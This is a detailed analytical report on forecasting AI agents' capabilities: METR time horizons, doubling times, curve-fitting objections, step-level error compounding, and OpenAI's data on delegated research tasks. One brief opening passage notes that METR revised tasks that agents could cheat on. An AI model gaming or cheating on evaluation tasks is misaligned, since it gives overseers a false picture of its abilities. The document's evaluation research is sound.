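Changing the tasks explains part of the faster pace. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could cheat on. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, with the original GPT-4 going from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. This made the trend steeper, reducing the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

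The starting year makes an even larger difference. In version 1.1 the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Another year of growth would give 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 at the middle one and about 92 at the fastest. The actual result, a working week, is closest to the middle forecast if that week is 40 hours.

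Other tests suggest the speed-up was real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 test, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

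### Forecasts and outcomes

Progress has been faster than the original trend. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours by November 2026, less than a fifth of the 40 hours METR announced. According to METR's January 2026 note on limitations, an extrapolation of the original trend reaches the one-month threshold of 167 hours in 2030. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, agents will reach that threshold around July 2027.

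Within a year, horizons were visibly growing faster than the trend had forecast. In the same note, METR estimates that they grew about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling every three and a half months. METR still lists the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months among the numbers that mattered most and says the original study got it about right.

According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), the original study noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, although only six data points supported this. Extending those rates to November 2026 gives time horizons of 16 to 100 hours. The result falls within that range, but anyone planning around it would have had to prepare for time horizons that differed by a factor of six.

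Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. The commenter was right to doubt that date, since METR's figures imply that even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

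In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that training on much more reinforcement learning could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but without a large jump.

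In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded in March that her median was much too low and guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

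A 40-hour working week is well above her first median and about equal to her 80th percentile. But her second forecast now looks too high, because reaching 100 hours would require another 1.3 doublings in the last six weeks of the year. The comparison is rough because she was predicting performance on tasks like those in the old suite, and the November suite also contains more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

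A forecast of steady doubling about every four months would have been more accurate than all of these. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing costs and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. The November figure, tenfold growth per year, shows no slowdown yet. However, twenty months is a short test period, and the forecasts are all judged against the same few models.

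### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Researchers can measure a 50% horizon well only if they have many tasks both shorter and longer than it. In 2025 the leading models had horizons mostly between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range in the original suite. Version 1.1 helped for a while, lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

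The larger suite soon became too easy for newer models. A month after the suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then added no new models to the chart until November, so for six months nobody could properly check forecasts for the best agents.

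The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. In its March analysis of modelling choices, METR found that 80% of single human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

Errors in estimating task length make the strongest models appear to solve longer tasks than they really did, because the tasks that seem longest often have overestimated lengths. METR's tentative correction lowers leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

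The choice of tasks can also have a large effect. About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by less than 10% but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop comes from a few machine learning tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 never solved and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

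Corrections like these can change the doubling time because they affect the strongest models most. The next table compares o3, which has a time horizon of 121 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten months later, and applies each correction only to Opus 4.6.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours | 3.9 months |
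| METR's central correction for noisy task lengths | 8.4 hours | 4.9 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 5.5 months |
| Largest correction METR couldn't exclude | 4.8 hours | 8.0 months |

Progress remains faster than the original seven-month trend in every row except the last. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, since noisy task lengths would affect o3 as well.

An error that affects all horizons equally matters much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the differences between people moved horizons by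 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that shifts the date when agents reach any threshold by about four months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. METR has the data needed to check this.

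### Does the fitted curve guarantee the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that a logistic fit makes a smooth exponential trend almost inevitable. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of how the curve can mislead. The model solved about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes. Its failures on all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, pulled the whole curve down.

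The post also reproduces the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, not which tasks it solved. To see why this works, suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks in each of the 16 doublings of length from one second to 18 hours. If a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon adds one sixteenth, or about six percentage points, to its score. If a model family gains six points every four months, its horizon therefore doubles every four months.

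Real scores behave similarly. A commenter on the post gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to roughly a threefold increase in METR's original horizon estimates, though it might look unimpressive on a chart of raw accuracy. In the imaginary suite, the same gain would correspond to a 2.7-fold increase.

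Converting scores to human time thus turns steady gains into exponential growth, but it can't make the gains steady. If scores had stopped rising for several months, the horizon would have stopped rising too. This is the main reason the objection doesn't show that the trend was inevitable.

The trend also holds under other ways of fitting the data. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line against the logarithm of task length and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success from tasks of similar length instead of fitting an overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* assumes only that success doesn't increase as tasks get longer, and again finds a doubling time of about four months.

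A separate dataset gives some support for treating the exact curve as unimportant. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's method with exponential decay on mathematical programming problems. The two methods rank models in nearly the same order and produce horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study still treats horizons as summaries of success on a particular benchmark, not as measurements of how models solve problems.

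Whether each doubling represents equal progress is harder to settle. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal intervals, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian give an example from METR's data. Difficulty plateaus for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

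Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's method with a flexible curve (a spline) shared by all models. They combined it with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

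The plateau makes growth since 2023 look somewhat more impressive than it was, because GPT-4 started near the bottom of the plateau. But the plateau can't explain the rapid growth since o3, which already had a two-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their rescaled estimates of ability almost match METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a better guide to general ability on METR's tasks than to the exact length of task an agent can complete.

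Their analysis gives more reason to doubt extrapolation. Difficulty may level off again among longer tasks, or it may start to rise more steeply. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for agents than week-long ones, a small improvement in ability could make horizons jump. If month-long tasks are much harder, horizons could stall even while agents keep improving.

### From horizons to dates

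The AI Futures Project has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The project's timelines model uses the horizon trend to estimate when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, a system that could take over the programming work at a leading AI company. Such a forecast depends on what time horizon the system would need and how quickly horizons will double in the future.

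Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

*d*(1 − *g*ⁿ)/(1 − *g*),

or simply *dn* when *g* is 1. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
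|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 7 | 16 | 22 |
| The same | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| 10% longer | 8 | 26 | 49 |

All three assumptions give nearly the same date for a one-month horizon, but their dates for a ten-year horizon are more than two years apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar setting, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to METR's note on limitations, changing this setting alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

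The argument for expecting doubling times to shorten is that an AI able to do any work a person can do would have no maximum task length, so its time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Cotra suggests this could happen by dividing work among agents. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split among several people because each action depends on the last, but most projects that take months or years consist of smaller pieces that a team can share. Once agents reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others complete the pieces, so they could keep making progress on projects of almost any size.

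Cotra doubts that this will work completely. People on long projects rely on a shared understanding that written instructions don't fully capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for agents that lack this understanding might take two months. Her argument depends on agents being able to divide projects well, and the evidence that they can is still weak.

The record so far doesn't show which assumption is right. In METR's original study, an exponential curve fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* later fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The four curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

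Very long horizons also have no settled meaning. Every task in METR's earlier suites is self-contained, whereas a person on a three-year project works with colleagues and gets feedback from a manager. According to METR's note on limitations, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the same feedback or could do the job alone. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. A project that takes one person a year but is easy to divide among many would then count as much shorter, which would change forecasts for the largest projects.

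## Can step-level measurements predict success on whole tasks?

We can't predict from past time horizons how quickly later doublings will come, because past horizons don't show what has to improve for those doublings to happen. Per-step error rates might show this, if they predict how often an agent finishes whole tasks. In most direct tests so far, multiplying step-level success rates underestimated how often agents finished whole tasks.

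### How accuracy turns into depth

The depth formula of Sinha and colleagues, *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* for a success rate *s*, becomes simpler when the error rate *e* = 1 − *p* is small. Then ln *p* is close to −*e*, so

*H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / *e*.

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives the extra depth for each unit of extra accuracy:

d*H*/d*p* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / *e*².

Because the error rate is squared here, raising accuracy by one percentage point adds almost nothing when errors are common and a lot when they are rare. The table uses the exact formula and a success rate of 50%.

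| Gain in accuracy per step | Depth before | Depth after | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 81% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 90% to 91% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 95% to 96% | 13.5 | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| 98% to 99% | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |

Sinha and colleagues place the start of the sharp growth at around 80% accuracy, which leading models already exceed on many question-answering benchmarks.

Measuring an agent's error rate takes more steps as the agent improves. An estimate with a standard error of about 10% of the error rate requires 100 observed errors, which takes 10,000 steps at an error rate of 1% and a million steps at 0.01%.

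The derivation also links steps to the time-horizon trend. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the hazard rate halves every 3.6 months, falling about 17% a month or 90% a year. A 40-hour horizon implies a 1.7% risk of failure per hour of human work, and a year later the risk would be 0.17%. If the hazard rate falls with task length, with a Weibull shape *k* of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon cuts the risk at any given length by the same 34% instead of by half.

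This explains the exponential growth of horizons, but not why the hazard rate should keep falling by the same fraction. Errors may decline as a power of the amount of training data or computing, which developers have been increasing exponentially. If so, horizons would grow more slowly once growth in developers' spending slowed. A hazard rate calculated from the horizon trend can't test this idea, because it contains the same information as the trend. For an independent test, researchers need to count errors on actual steps.

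### Multiplying milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate how often an agent would complete a dangerous task that it almost never completes. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, divides such a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Researchers start the agent from a prepared state in which all earlier milestones are complete, run it several times, and record how often it passes the next one. The estimate for the whole task is the product

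P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁),

where P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after completing the first.

The method makes rare successes easier to measure. Suppose an agent passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. Running the whole task 100 times would have a 90% chance of producing no successes. Because each milestone covers roughly a third of the task, a researcher could attempt each one 100 times for about the same effort. This would reduce the standard error of the estimated success rate on the whole task from 0.32 percentage points to 0.05.

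Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the product of milestone success rates with the real success rate on ten tasks. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and involved a terminal, Python code, logic or mathematics. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method. GPT-4o attempted most of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo the easier ones. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from states the model had reached in successful runs.

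Under strict grading, a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer for every milestone in the right order. The product predicted the success rate well under this rule, and the real rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When Højmark and colleagues graded only the final answer, which is usually all that matters in practice, the product was consistently too low, and the real rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks.

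The product was too low because it includes only one route to the answer. Agents sometimes solved a task in a different order or without completing every milestone. If an agent passes each of two milestones half the time, the product is 25%. If it also finishes a fifth of the runs in which it misses the first milestone, its real success rate is 35%. Højmark and colleagues expect the gap to grow on complex work. For example, someone debugging a large codebase can often fix the faults in several different orders.

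Phuong and colleagues had a second method for tasks on which the agent couldn't pass a milestone. At each step, an expert looks through the model's possible next actions, starting with the most probable, and picks the first one likely to make progress. If that action is the *i*th on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is right, so ten such steps reduce it to less than 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates hardly correlated with real success rates.

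These experiments used models that are now more than two years old, but the reasons for the bias don't depend on the model.

### Newer tests

A similar bias appears with a much stronger model in *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write software for scientific imaging. It has separate tests for planning a solution, writing the individual functions, and writing the whole program. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 29.8% of the whole tasks. The next table combines these results. The counts in its two middle rows are calculated from the published percentages.

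| Result on the separate tests | Tasks | Completed from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and functions correct | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Only the plan correct | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Only the functions correct | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Neither correct | 22 | 3 (14%) |

The plan was correct on 51% of tasks and the functions on 23%. Multiplying these rates predicts 12% success, less than half the real rate. Twelve of the model's 17 successes came on tasks where it had failed at least one of the separate tests. *Imaging-101* attributes these successes to recovery during the full run. However, the model failed two of the seven tasks where it had passed both separate tests.

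Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate even the share of runs with no wrong step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A planning program calculated the distance to the goal after every action, and an action counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. At 20 steps, the product of the average success rates at each step was 49%, but the actual rate of error-free runs was 62%. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

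The gap arises because errors are concentrated in some runs, which leaves more of the other runs intact. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and the correlation between their outcomes (ρ) is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, rather than the 81% given by multiplying the two rates. The gap is larger if both steps succeed only when the agent knows the required software library, and always succeed when it does. If it knows the library in half of its tasks, each step succeeds 50% of the time and both succeed together 50% of the time, but multiplying the rates would give 25%.

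Multiplying each step's success rate among runs with no earlier error would give the exact chance that a run has no errors. But fewer runs remain error-free as the task goes on, so the later rates become hard to measure. This chance also differs from the task's success rate, because an error-free run can reach the step limit without finishing, and about 10% of Qwen's runs that contained an error still succeeded.

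Step-level prediction did work in the million-step Hanoi experiment. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested models on a random subset of steps and used the measured success rates to estimate how many votes the system would need, how much it would cost and how likely it was to succeed. The full run succeeded. Unlike a software project, this puzzle has an exactly known number of steps, correct moves that are all known in advance, and an error rate that barely changes as the puzzle grows.

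### Retries and rare successes

Outside a test, an agent may be able to try again after a failure, and the value of another try depends on how much progress the failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends the milestone method to this case. Let *p* be the chance of passing each of *k* milestones, and *B* the total number of attempts at individual milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is approximately *Bp*ᵏ when success is rare. If the agent keeps all its progress, the chance is approximately (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!.

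With four milestones, a 0.1% chance of passing each, and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a probability of one in 10 billion and the second gives about four in a million. The same test results can therefore produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of about 40,000.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculate what can be ruled out from a "clean sheet", a test without a single success. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The evidence supports that conclusion for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

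These guarantees assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. The test doesn't check this assumption. The guarantees also don't cover routes that skip a milestone, and such routes caused the bias that Højmark and colleagues found.

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids fixed milestones. Højmark and colleagues suggested it as a possible replacement, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method starts many outputs and periodically shifts more of the sampling budget to those that seem most likely to end in the rare event, based on signals inside the model. In general, such methods copy promising outputs and divide the original's statistical weight among the copies,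 so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. On safety-related tasks, the method estimated rare probabilities more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling. However, it estimates the risk from an existing model and doesn't forecast how a later model will perform.

### Both methods on a month of work

The trend method can forecast when agents will complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a working month. It starts from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months. The 50% horizon would reach 160 hours after two doublings, or about seven months. Higher success rates on 160-hour tasks require a longer 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on the shape of the success curve.

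| Success required on 160-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed, constant hazard | Months | 50% horizon needed, *k* = 0.6 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 hours | 7 | 160 hours | 7 |
| 80% | 497 hours | 13 | 1,058 hours | 17 |
| 99% | 11,000 hours | 29 | 186,000 hours | 44 |

The last row extends the trend far beyond anything researchers can test. 186,000 hours is 93 years of work for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

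The step method requires an estimate of how many steps a task takes. Khanal and colleagues reported tool-call counts ranging from about 4 per human hour for document work to 33 for software. If those rates held over a 160-hour month of work, a month-long task would take between 640 and 5,300 steps. To have a 50% chance of finishing, the agent could make at most one unrepaired error per 920 steps on the 640-step task, or one per 7,600 on the 5,300-step task. For a 99% chance, the limits are one per 64,000 and one per 530,000.

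A forecaster also needs a starting error rate. The SWE-bench runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* averaged 28 steps. After a correct step, the software agents made an error on the next step 3.0% of the time. At that rate, 43% of 28-step runs would contain no mistake. The agents still solved 72% of the runs with mistakes, so the overall success rate would be 84%, which corresponds to one unrepaired error in about 160 steps.

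The remaining input is how fast unrepaired errors decline. If they halve every 3.6 months, as the hazard rate implied by the trend does, the two methods compare as follows.

| Success required on 160-hour tasks | Time-horizon trend | Step method, 640 steps | Step method, 5,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 13–17 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 29–44 months | 31 months | 42 months |

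The overlap between the two methods' ranges at 80% and 99% isn't independent support for either method, because the step method takes its rate of improvement from the trend. Its starting error rate also comes from a mixture of models, including some weaker than the agents with 40-hour horizons. If a forecaster calculated that error rate from the 40-hour horizon too, and the hazard rate were constant, the number of steps would cancel out and the two methods would agree exactly.

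### Where the step method gets its numbers

The step forecast requires five inputs that the trend method doesn't need separately: what counts as a step, how many steps a task has, how fast errors decline, what share of errors the agent repairs, and how correlated the errors are.

How often agents repair their errors can by itself change the forecast considerably. The terminal agents in *Locating Hidden Failures* rarely recovered from errors, and their runs averaged 33 steps. For them, the same calculation gives one unrepaired error in about 29 steps. Starting from that rate instead of the software agents' rate would delay every date in the step columns by almost nine months.

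Steps are just as difficult to define and count, because an agent can put many commands into one turn. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the result of one before choosing the next. To estimate depth, they told agents how many turns they could take and looked for the smallest limit under which a model still passed.

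Huang and colleagues audited 734 terminal tasks from six datasets and found that 94% of the synthetic tasks that models solved needed at most three turns. Many turns in ordinary runs therefore reflect a model's habits more than the demands of the task. The number of turns a task needs, called its depth, helped predict which tasks were difficult after accounting for the amount of work, but the number of turns in an ordinary run did not. Estimates of depth also depend on the models used, since adding a second model lowered the estimate for 25% of the existing tasks it attempted.

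If newer agents take fewer and larger steps, the error rate per step can rise while the agents improve. An agent that takes 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step finishes 37% of its tasks. A successor that does the same work in ten steps with 95% accuracy per step finishes 60%. A forecaster who tracked only the error rate per step would see it rise from 1% to 5% and conclude that agents were getting worse.

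A single hard step can make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose a task has 99 steps that the agent gets right 99.99% of the time and one that it gets right 30% of the time. The agent completes the task about 30% of the time, but a forecast that assumes every step has the average accuracy of 99.3% would be 49%. If researchers test 50 steps chosen at random from many such tasks, they have a 60% chance of missing the hard kind, and would then predict 99% success. Doubling the number of easy steps would hardly change the real success rate, but a forecast that still used the 99.3% average would drop to 24%.

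If steps are independent, averaging the success rates of easy and hard steps within one task makes the forecast too high. Averaging step success rates across easy and hard tasks before applying the power formula makes it too low, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who averages in both ways can't tell which error is larger without checking whole-task results.

Correlation estimates depend on what counts as a correct step. In the ALFWorld runs, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free history was 0.035 when an action only had to avoid moving away from the goal, and 0.395 when it had to make progress. Lin and colleagues calculated both figures across repeated attempts at the same games, so differences in difficulty between games can't explain them.

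Asking an agent how confident it is would take less work than scoring its steps, but it hasn't worked well. In ALFWorld, two small open models predicted their chances of finishing less accurately than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. One of the models tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's stated confidence in each answer across a chain of four questions. The result greatly overestimated the model's success, mainly because the model was overconfident about each answer.

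### A fair contest

A fair comparison would give both methods the same older models and the same short tasks, then ask them to predict results they hadn't seen. For example, each could use models released before a certain date and tasks of up to four hours, with outcomes for whole tasks and scores for individual steps. Predictions for three groups of results would then test different parts of a forecast:

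- Older models on longer tasks test the shape of the success curve.
- Newer models on short tasks test the pace of improvement.
- Newer models on longer tasks test the complete forecast.

Each method would have to give a probability for every model and task before anyone ran the test. The step method would also have to predict how many steps a new agent will take. Using the actual number would leak information about the outcome, because stuck agents keep taking steps. In a question-answering experiment by Lin and colleagues, 77% of runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

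One way to grade the predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Checking very high success rates would still take many attempts, since agents with 99% and 99.9% reliability differ by an expected nine failures in 1,000. Including a third, very simple forecasting method, such as using the previous model's success rate on tasks of similar length, would show whether either of the other two predicts better than a simple baseline.

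The organisers would also have to hold constant the software around each model and the limit on each agent's computing. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit changes both the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and the apparent speed of progress. Uncertainty estimates should treat each task and each model as a unit, because even a thousand steps from one model are evidence about only that model.

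Nobody appears to have published this test. Højmark and colleagues compared milestones with complete runs, but on the same tasks and models. Mittal used error rates from synthetic tasks to project a 30% success rate on the 30-step tasks typical of SWE-bench, but didn't check the projection against later agents. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came closer to the calendar half of the test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They backtested six forecasting methods, none of which starts from errors on individual steps. Some predict benchmark scores directly from a model's release date or the computing used to train it. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human comparisons, and then convert it into a benchmark score.

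## Do the forecasts carry over to real work?

Most tests of agents use tasks that researchers built or selected for the purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) instead covers real work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. The table shows how often the agents finished tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

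| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

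### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, describes the original method. An AI agent classified the researchers' tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a human would need, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI has since updated the method and used the new version for the comparison between March and October.

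An agent gets no credit in the table for a task if a person intervened, even if the work turned out well. In the September data, which cover the preceding six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Researchers may also intervene when nothing has gone wrong, for example because they changed their minds about what they want.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because this definition allows for human direction, an agent can meet it while needing help on most tasks that take a person a single day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still called humans "central to AI development".

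EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. The September report shows that the mix of work changed. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, the work with the 79% success rate.

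Such a change can raise the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all others, average success rises from 30% to 47% when monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks. But OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which could hide some of the agents' progress. Comparing success on a fixed mix of tasks would remove much of this uncertainty.

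### Does success compound on delegated tasks?

If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band should be about twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour band, so we can predict the success rate on the longer tasks by squaring the rate on the shorter ones.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Predicted on 4–8 hour tasks | Observed on 4–8 hour tasks |
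|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Success fell much less than predicted in both months. A Weibull curve through the two bands has a shape *k* of 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October, both lower than the 0.6 that Ord considers typical on METR's tasks. The tasks probably differ in more than length. If they didn't, these low values would suggest that agents recover from many of their errors, or at least that their risk of failure drops as they go.

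The mix of easy and hard work accounts for part of the gap between 21% and 35%. Suppose 39% of the shorter tasks are as easy as monitoring and the rest are as hard as inference code, which matches October's average success rate of 46%. If doubling a task's length squares the success rate for each kind of work separately, agents would complete 28% of the longer tasks. That closes half the gap without any error recovery.

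Errors in the estimated human times could explain nearly all of this gap. If a quarter of the tasks in each band really belonged in the other, the true success rates for October would be about 52% on the shorter tasks and 30% on the longer ones. Compounding predicts 27% for the longer tasks, the square of the rate for the shorter ones. For March, the true rates would be 28% and 8%, which matches the compounding prediction. Errors of this size are realistic because the bands are only a factor of two wide, and METR's own estimates of task length are sometimes off by more than a factor of four.

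Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Someone who hands over a three-hour job without much thought may hesitate over an eight-hour one, or write better instructions for it. The long tasks agents receive would then be easier than long tasks in general.

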